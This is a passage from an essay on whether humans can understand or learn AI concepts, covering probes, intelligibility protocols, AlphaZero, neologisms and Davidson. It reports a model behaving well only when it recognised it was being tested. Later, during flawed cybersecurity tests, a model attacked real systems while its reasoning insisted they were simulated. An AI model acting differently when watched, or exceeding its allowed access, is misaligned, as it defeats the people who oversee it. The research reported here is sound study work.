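
A similar argument has changed how some researchers study the insides of models. Many of them had hoped that sparse autoencoders would recover the concepts a model really uses, but they had no list of the true concepts to compare the features with, so it was hard to tell whether the method worked. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing the method on a practical task, detecting when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful.

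The researchers expected the autoencoders to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use anything in the activations, including accidental patterns in the training examples. If the autoencoder's features correspond to the model's real concepts, a probe restricted to a few relevant features should be less affected by those patterns and perform better on unfamiliar prompts.

The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model. To make the task hard, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. They also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets, and some used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings absent from the training examples.

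Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. With around 20 features, the probe did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose useful information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, compared with roughly 0.002 on familiar ones.

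This is good evidence that people can detect something they care about without first finding the model's own concept of it. Smith and colleagues doubt that models contain a set of "true concepts" at all. But they offer several explanations of the result. The model may not treat harmful intent as a single concept, or it may have the concept but the autoencoder fails to isolate it.

The autoencoders also helped the probe succeed. Among the features that best separated an early version of the data, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem in other ways, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did get similar results with simpler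 tools in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Still, somebody had to examine the correlation and see that it was the wrong one.

Later work also gives reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders recover concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

Some researchers thought the harmful-intent experiment was a poor test. Sam Marks replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not improve such probes much on unfamiliar prompts. He also said that a probe used only as a classifier is not really an interpretability method, because nobody uses it to learn anything about the model.

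Another commenter in that discussion suggested that the model might have a concept of "schmarmful intent" that correlates at 0.98 with what people call harmful intent. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops fight with "schmonor", something slightly different from honour. If the general wants to predict what the troops will do, she should learn about schmonor, but that may not help her much if she wants them to fight with honour. I think this is the best point anyone made about the experiment. The team tested whether people could find their own category in the model, and the linear probe is very good for that. The test provides much less evidence about how to find the model's category, which people need to predict what the model will do.

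By December 2025, the team had turned the approach into a general policy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers judge their methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a more distant goal. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about whether they had made progress towards the goal.

The main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. This was partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better one. The researchers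 understood very little of the model's internal workings, but they still learned that the original result was misleading.

I find this example persuasive as a case for partial understanding, but less so as a case for mere correlation. Google DeepMind's interpretation holds only if the direction really is related to being tested. If subtracting it simply disrupted the model, the bad behaviour might have been a side effect. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty for such work, and it is a question about what the direction represents. The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

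The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, worried that the approach would steer people away from basic science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Usefulness is a sensible way to choose between tools for a known task, but it helps less when researchers don't yet know what to ask.

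### Measuring mutual intelligibility by message tags

The arguments so far mostly concern people understanding machines. One group of researchers has tried to define understanding in both directions without examining the internal workings of either the person or the machine. They start from Michie's idea that a machine may use any internal representation as long as it can communicate what it has learned in a form people can follow. Michie called a learning system "strong" if it could do this and "ultra-strong" if it could also teach people to perform better.

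Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, turned this into a set of rules for conversation called the PXP protocol. Two agents discuss a case, such as an X-ray. Each sends the other a prediction and an explanation, and each reply carries a tag:

- **Ratify** means that the sender agrees with both the prediction and the explanation.
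- **Revise** means that the sender disagreed with something and has changed its own view.
- **Refute** means that the sender disagrees with either the prediction or the explanation and is not changing its view.
- **Reject** means that the sender disagrees with both.

A conversation counts as intelligible to an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both agents. Anyone can therefore tell whether a conversation was intelligible from the tags, without reading the messages.

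The rules handle some cases well. Suppose a machine reaches the right diagnosis by luck but gives a nonsensical explanation. If the doctor keeps refuting the explanation and each revision is also nonsense, the conversation never counts as intelligible to the doctor.

The rules handle disagreement less well. A mathematician might refute a proof because she found a mistake in it or because she couldn't follow it, and the rules give both cases the same tag. Baskar and colleagues therefore decided that refuting alone should not count as understanding. They applied the rules to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a machine's explanations of 30 chest X-rays, and counted 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. So only 17 explanations count as intelligible. But in one case they describe, the radiologist objected that the explanation failed to mention a cloudy area in the upper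 right lung. It is hard to see how someone could make this objection without understanding the explanation. The informal principles at the start of their paper do treat a refuted explanation as intelligible, which would raise the count from 17 to 28.

The protocol also relies on some shared understanding, because both agents must already agree on when two predictions match and when two explanations are equivalent. Baskar and colleagues call such agents compatible and suggest that the agents could reach this agreement before the conversation starts. A defender of shared concepts could fairly say that reaching it is most of the difficulty.

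In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) tested the rules on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays in one task and proposed ways to synthesise small-molecule drugs in the other. Each experimental condition had 20 sessions of at most ten messages, and the model always sent the first. The X-ray figures are medians over five runs.

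| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Drug synthesis | Drug synthesis, chemist 1 | Drug synthesis, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the model | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Mestha and colleagues call a session strong for an agent if the agent only ever ratifies or revises, and ultra-strong if it also revises at least once. They intend "ultra-strong" to capture Michie's idea of being taught something.

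The high numbers in the first row are less impressive because the "human" in the X-ray sessions was a database of diagnoses and reports that experts had written earlier. The database could never revise, so a session could count as intelligible to it only if it ratified. It did so if, at some point, Claude's diagnosis matched the recorded one and a second language model judged the two reports consistent. A session could therefore count as "intelligible to the human" without any person understanding it. The second model might also have judged two reports consistent because they used similar words, when a radiologist might have disagreed.

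Agreement may also have been fairly easy to reach. Under the protocol, an agent that refutes an answer sends its own answer with the tag, so the model could come to agree by adopting the answer it had just received. In the X-ray sessions, Mestha and colleagues let the model revise only when this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, which gives some protection against empty agreement. They did not use this check with the two chemists, and found that the model could then count as understanding a chemist's messages without improving at the task. They also prevented both sides from rejecting anything in the first few messages, so an early disagreement about everything received the milder tag.

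The drug sessions are more informative because real chemists took part. In the first set, a chemist co-author gave the verdicts, although the paper also lists those sessions among those where a database stood in for the human. Chemists can change their minds, so the zeros in the last three columns are not automatic. The zeros don't quite show that no chemist learned anything, since a chemist who refuted one message and revised her view after the next would not count. But in every session that was strong for the human, the human accepted the model's first answer straight away. The tags show the model changing its answers in many sessions but include no clear example of the model teaching a chemist anything.

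The chemist with less chemical expertise had 19 intelligible sessions, and the other had 17. Mestha and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, because the model can propose very different plans for the same molecule. They are probably right, but this variation also means that a chemist who had agreed with one plan might have had little idea what the model would propose if she asked again.

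## The view that differing concepts can be bridged or learned

On the bridging view, people can build an understanding of an AI by learning its concepts. A chemist who agrees with a model's plans but can't guess the next one could study how the model sorts molecules until she can sort them the same way. Similarly, a visitor to a foreign country starts with rough equivalents for local words and later learns to use the words themselves.

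### Bridging and integration

In their book about Lucie's credit score, Cappelen and Dever wanted to show how an AI system's output could mean what we mean. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider what to do if it doesn't. They imagine a community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and finds a crucial factor. It points to a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as examples. The factor might be a known parasite, but it might also be something that no human word or phrase describes. Translation would then be impossible, because to translate a sentence we need one of our own with the same content.

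Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways forward. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a content of ours that is close enough to the AI's. Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name, yet they can still communicate if the senses are similar. Contents can also overlap, as when a description of a painting captures only part of what the painting shows. If the AI's factor were asthma plus something we can't identify, a doctor who took it to mean asthma would still get part of the message.

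When no content of ours is similar to an AI's or overlaps with it, we can look for one that does the same job. Cappelen and Dever give the example of "ouch", which on one view expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement has the same content. But someone who hears it as "I am in pain" will still know to get off the speaker's foot. Cappelen and Dever call this "communication*" because it may not be communication in the strict sense. It works between people because we know what human utterances are for. They admit that our ideas about what utterances are for are deeply human-centred, and that we would need a more general account to find the right match for an AI's outputs.

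The second way is integration, which means acquiring the machine's concept. Suppose the AI flashes a red light whenever it detects its factor. We could coin the word "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". We could then say truly that the birds are gloobish. But we couldn't recognise a gloobish thing without the AI, and we would have no idea how to make something less gloobish. Cappelen and Dever compare this to defining "iliadic" as whatever the first lines of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can use the word straight away and still not know that the lines are about anger.

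If "gloobish" means "whatever the AI calls gloobish", the AI is part of the word's definition, and Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference. They would prefer metasemantic deference, in which the AI helps determine which property "gloobish" refers to but isn't part of the word's meaning. Most people use "arthritis" this way, since they mean the disease and not "whatever doctors call arthritis". Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to an AI like this, because deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more than we do, and an AI may not know anything.

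Even if we can share the concept of gloobishness, we might know very little about it, like the patient who has the concept of arthritis but believes he has it in his thigh. We would still need to learn which things are gloobish and why. Cappelen and Dever mention that people might learn an alien category from examples.

### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues, who wanted a separate name for the sentiment unit's concept, argue more generally for inventing words. They picture the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two partly overlapping sets. As a possible example of a concept that only machines have, they point to the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished professional players. They suggest that AlphaGo had recognised some general pattern that people still haven't identified. They also expect many concepts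 that seem to be shared to differ on close inspection.

They think new words would help because successful words have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, and "thing" applies to so much that it tells us very little. "Doomscroll" caught on because it falls between these extremes. A complete record of a network's calculations, like the word for the chairs, is too specific to help with the next case. Words also combine, so someone who knows "house" and "boat" can make a good guess at "houseboat".

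In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) gave an example from her own language. The Korean word "jeong" names a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim said she would have to tell foreigners a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood it. She expects this to be harder with machines, since they don't share even basic things with us, such as having families or wanting to survive.

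One objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close without any new words, because larger models keep getting better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still behave in ways people can't make sense of. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change the answer. They add that machines that surpass people will widen the gap. The second reply is weaker, because a machine can beat people without having any concept that people lack, as Ken Thompson's table of chess moves did. We therefore have to measure how far human and machine concepts coincide rather than infer it from performance alone.

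Another objection is that we already have all the words we need, since we can always describe a new concept using old ones. Hewitt and colleagues allow that a description may exist for any concept, but think it could be too long to be practical. They ask us to imagine having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support the claim in their paper's title that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. Kim gave her audience a rough idea of jeong in a few ordinary English sentences.

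They also tested the idea on Google's Gemma, with one new word meant to convey the human concept of variety. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

Another word was meant to work in the opposite direction, so that people could learn what Gemma considers a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained the word on the best and worst of them. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma's lowest-scoring answers were often refusals, so the word did reveal something about its standards. But the overall effect was small. On average, Gemma scored the "extremely good" answers 3.8 and the "extremely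 not good" ones 3.2.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people don't have.

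They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction, v, in AlphaZero's activations. To choose a move, AlphaZero uses its network to search through possible continuations. The search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. If a concept is the reason for the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for a direction that satisfies

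minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the entries in v. Keeping it small makes most of the entries zero, which removes irrelevant information. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a test of this method on strategic themes that chess players already have names for. When the researchers strengthened the direction for a theme in AlphaZero's activations, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. So directions found by this method can affect how AlphaZero plays, at least for familiar concepts.

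To find unfamiliar ones, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
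- **Novelty.** They measured how well they could reconstruct each direction from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's own games produced, and from patterns that grandmasters' games produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

The novelty filter compares how AlphaZero and people play, but how people play is only a rough guide to which concepts they have. A grandmaster might understand an idea but think it too risky to use. The teachability filter makes the study an easier test of the bridging view, because although it was meant to remove useless concepts, it would also have removed any that were too strange for an earlier AlphaZero to learn.

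In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the extra bishop move is not the waste it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn's advance. When players sacrifice a queen, it is usually for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here the gain comes slowly.

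Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

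| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. This is impressive because, according to Kim, coaches can spend months teaching players at this level one new thing. But each grandmaster saw different concepts, so the evidence for any one concept comes from one person and about eight puzzles. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

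Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how uncertain the average is) of 0.12. That looks too small, because if three concepts showed no change and two got worse by at least one puzzle each, the gains must vary enough to put the standard error at about 0.3 or more. The average gain would still probably be real, but less certain than reported.

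After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement, though they think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped settle this, but the researchers made that kind of comparison only for the AI student.

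The scores may understate what the players learned, because someone can understand an idea without trusting it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* notes that in the last round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

The new concepts are hard to describe. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, describes the last stage of this kind of research as translating concepts into a form that people can interpret. In the chess study, the researchers had to use puzzles for this because their method doesn't produce descriptions. They describe the bishop concept as using an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, which fits a great deal of good chess. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what the example positions have in common.

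The grandmaster who missed the bishop move understood it afterwards, explaining that the advanced pawn would give White a target when attacking on that side of the board. The player had solved none of the earlier puzzles for this concept but solved two of the four new ones. That suggests the player had learned something that carried over to new positions, even if nobody can say exactly what.

### Teaching a language model a new word

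The grandmasters learned without words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier experiments with words and tests whether a model can explain what a new word means to it.

A language model starts by converting each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt. The new embedding started as a copy of the one for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single".

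Each training question ended with a request such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" stands for the new word. The label is for human readers, and the model had to learn the meaning from the examples. Each question came with a chosen answer that flattered the user and a rejected answer of Gemma's usual kind. Training changed the embedding, E, to

minimise over E the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

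where x is the question including the new word, y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The penalty L falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable compared with the rejected one, and also as the chosen answer becomes more probable in its own right.

The researchers trained seven words in this way, each on 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured each concept by counting words or sentences, or by having another model rate the answers. They then worked out how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples the new word had closed:

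gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training examples' score − usual score)

Next, the researchers asked Gemma what the new words meant. They asked for synonyms and posed twelve open questions, such as what answers of this kind are like. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turned Gemma's replies into a single instruction. To check these explanations, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the instruction and measured Gemma's answers again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

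| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked very well for every kind of answer except long ones. The long descriptions did nearly as well on average, which is surprising because the training examples never described the words. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma said that such answers were "like a digital shrug". Once Gemma had learned to produce a kind of answer, it could often say something useful about it.

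One exception was the word for frequent use of "like", which closed the whole gap, while its description closed only 32%. Even that figure may overstate how well Gemma described the habit, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred the habit from how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. The same could have happened with the words for short answers, since a reply's length is obvious whatever it says.

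Gemma's synonyms for this word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". They are unrelated to saying "like" and much closer to "single", the word whose embedding the researchers started from. The synonyms may reflect where the embedding started more than what it had learned.

The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, so by this measure it worked better than the word itself. But it told the model to reply with things like a randomly selected word or a string of characters, while the training examples came from a request for factually wrong or badly flawed answers. Both kinds of answer would rate as very wrong. Someone who relied on the description would expect gibberish and might believe a fluent but false answer.

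### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early, informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. Gemma responded with a made-up etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and a list that included "no", "absence" and "lack". Hewitt recalls in his blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that the team thought "lack" was clearly wrong and considered the experiment a failure.

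When Hewitt's team added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been part of the training, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt thinks "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence", because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

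Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on machines. Gemma also suggested "record" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, but asking for "a record answer" left the average length at 42.8 sentences, so the effect of "lack" isn't just a reaction to an odd request.

It is less clear that only machines can understand the synonym. The researchers relied on their own sense of "lack", and they knew what the word was supposed to mean. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and keep the answer brief. The transfer to Gemini is also weaker evidence than transfer to another company's model would be, because Google makes both models and they may have learned from similar text.

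### Whether people have learned anything

These experiments show that researchers can control a model with a new word. They show much less about whether people can acquire an alien concept, because all seven concepts were already human ones. The researchers produced the training answers by giving a model English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible".

One further experiment comes closer. Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together, for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday concept like the third. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt instead. The words could also be combined, as concepts must be. On requests for all three qualities, the new words scored 0.48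 on a combined measure of success and the examples scored 0.39, though 0.48 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

But people didn't learn what makes an answer probable to Gemini. They got a word that they could use in a sentence and that Gemma would act on, which puts them very close to someone who can say "gloobish". Plug-in evaluation can't show that they understand more than this, because it tests whether a model responds to an explanation. "Lack" did well on this test, yet the researchers learned so little from the word that they first dismissed it. A better test would give people the explanation and ask them to pick out which of a set of new answers the word had produced.

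The chess study tested grandmasters on new positions, but someone who thinks reliable correlation is enough could say they had merely come to agree with AlphaZero more often. The scores alone can't rule this out. It would be more convincing if a grandmaster could predict where one of AlphaZero's plans would stop working, and AlphaZero then avoided the plan in those positions. To work toward this, players could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, as Schut and colleagues suggest.

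## Whether a machine could have concepts no human can translate

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles already shared a board, rules and an aim with it. A machine that categorized the world very differently might give people no such starting point. But as the philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), we could never have good reason to think we had met a language wholly beyond translation.

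### Davidson's argument

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide, a task he called radical interpretation. Suppose a stranger says the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. We might take it to mean "It's raining", but that assumes the stranger has noticed the rain and is speaking sincerely. We need to know what the stranger believes to work out what the sentence means, yet we mostly learn what people believe from what they say. Davidson's solution was to start by assuming that the stranger agrees with us about most things, then look for translations that make most of the sentences the stranger accepts true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreters had to follow it because they couldn't begin without it, though they may later find that the stranger is wrong about something in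 particular.

In the 1974 paper, Davidson argued against the popular idea that different cultures or periods have conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, so different that nobody can translate between them. He noted that people who describe such schemes do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", and then explained in English what Hopi sentences meant.

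The extreme case is a language in which we can't translate any significant range of sentences. Davidson's argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. To recognise an activity as speech, we have to see the speaker as having many detailed beliefs and intentions.
2. We can't attribute such detailed beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can translate much of what they say.
3. We therefore can't recognise an activity as speech unless we can translate much of it.
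4. So we could never have evidence both that something is a language and that it is wholly untranslatable.

Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright, for instance, must intentionally present herself as believing it. It is hard to see how we could attribute anything so specific to a speaker whose words meant nothing to us. But Davidson says only that this "seems unlikely". He admits that the case against untranslatable languages remains obscure until someone explains how translating a speaker's words is connected with describing her beliefs. Later he asks whether we could recognise a language in some other way, perhaps as a set of sentences that fits its speakers' experience. He answers that fitting all the evidence amounts to being true, and that we have no idea what it would mean for sentences to be true if we could never translate them.

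Davidson also considers a case where we might translate Saturnian into English, and a speaker of Saturnian might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would first have to know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. People who use one AI model to explain another face much the same problem.

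Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only what we could have evidence for, and things can exist without our ever having evidence of them, like stars whose light will never reach us. It also applies only to a total failure of translation. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, and thinks we can make sense of those failures against the background of what we share. Translation could fail in this partial way with an AI that had a few concepts we lacked.

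### The talking lion

Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." On a common reading, this is because the lion's way of life is too different from ours. Wittgenstein assumes that the lion is talking, whereas Davidson would ask how we could tell. In Cappelen and Dever's version of Wittgenstein's thought, what our thoughts and words are useful for depends on the kind of creature we are. We have senses, keep track of particular objects over time, and exchange information with one another. The fewer of these traits another creature shares, the harder it is for us to see what its words are for.

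Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about understanding lions, which resemble us in many of these ways. An AI system is less like us than a lion is, because it plausibly has no appetites, fears or body. But people train AI systems to draw distinctions that people care about, such as between malignant and benign tumours. Cappelen and Dever conclude that AI systems are "fundamentally different, but not alien".

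### Interpreting systems that act

Cappelen and Dever also give a reason why radical interpretation might fail with an AI: we might recognise that a system is classifying things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matches its own. Their imaginary system that grouped hospital patients with migrating birds and a spell of high pressure could be an example. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that interpretation always produces a translation, but it doesn't refute Davidson on total failure of translation. We can tell that the system is classifying patients and birds only because we already know that its outputs pick them out.

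Their other reason is that interpretation might not be able to begin, because it needs a speaker with beliefs and desires, or at least one that acts rationally. Cappelen and Dever thought that familiar AI systems had nothing like desires and only loose analogues of beliefs. Their example of a language model was GPT-3, which only continued text.

This reason is weaker for current models that act as agents. They plan, use software tools and pursue goals over many steps, so an interpreter can observe their actions as well as their words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that language models' choices were coherent enough to describe with a utility function, a scale of how strongly a system prefers each outcome. It points out that such a scale can summarise a model's choices without identifying the internal states that produce them.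 But a radical interpreter starts from what a speaker says and does, so coherent choices may be enough to start interpreting a model.

Acting as an agent doesn't make a model easy to interpret, though. Pierucci and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up let them reach other organisations' real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic, which investigated the incidents, warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

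The principle of charity doesn't determine how to interpret the model. If we take it at its word, it was wrong about something obvious, but if we credit it with knowing the truth, it was insincere. It may also have made no difference to the model whether the systems were real. All of these interpretations use ordinary human concepts, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that the case is not evidence of an alien concept.

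Codes that machines invent for themselves are a better test of Davidson's argument. In older experiments that Pierucci and colleagues mention, AI agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly for them but that people found hard to interpret. These codes seem to be communication that we can recognise but not translate. However, the researchers had already begun to translate them, because they had set the task and so knew roughly what the messages had to be about.

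### Whether a language model has a world of its own

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that a language model has no senses and so doesn't refer to the outside world, but builds a self-contained world from the relations among words. It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", for example, but neither word reminds it of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument to oppose her view. We can notice a model's mistakes only because we take most of its sentences to be about the same things as our own. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings, it is wrong about the same battle we mean. If it were describing a separate world, we would have no grounds for calling the date wrong.

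Denson thinks we can interpret a model's text without supposing that the model believes it. The people who wrote the training data connect the text to the world, although training breaks the link between any one writer's belief and any one sentence the model produces. This is plausible, but it weakens the argument Denson borrows from Davidson, which assumes that we can't recognise speech without attributing beliefs to the speaker. If that assumption is false, someone could claim to recognise an untranslatable machine language without attributing any beliefs to the machine. Denson could reply that the human writers' beliefs take the place of the model's, but that would work only for machines that learned from human writing.

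Denson also separates a model's sentences from the calculations that produce them. Nobody can translate the lists of numbers inside a model into English, but he doesn't count this as a failure of translation, because the numbers aren't a language. The same is true of neural activity. If he is right, Davidson's argument leaves open whether a model's internal states could represent distinctions we have no concepts for.

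### Finding a state without knowing what it means

In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues proposed a way to look for such states, which they call xeno-representations. Let M be all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and let H be those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. The xeno-representations are whatever remains:

X = M \ H

Nothing in this definition guarantees that X has any members.

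Their main proposal is to separate identifying a state from interpreting it. Researchers might know where a state occurs in a model, which inputs activate it and what changing it does, but not what it represents. They could still refer to it by a number or by the procedure that detects it. A candidate for an untranslatable concept must pass three tests. First, researchers must be able to find the same state repeatedly across a defined range of inputs. Second, intervening on it must affect the model's computation or behaviour, and do so more specifically than a random change of similar size. Third, the available methods for interpreting it must give weak or unstable answers while the state itself remains stable.

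The requirement about meaning is the hardest to apply, because it depends on how good the methods are. A state might be hard to label because it mixes two familiar concepts or because the methods are poor. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a state with clear effects may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

Pierucci and colleagues have not found a xeno-representation, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. People might call this "violated expectation", but the model could be tracking something more precise. Another example is a state that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a spelling feature. This would be unusual, but they say people could describe it completely, so it's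 hard to see why they include it.

### The cardinality argument

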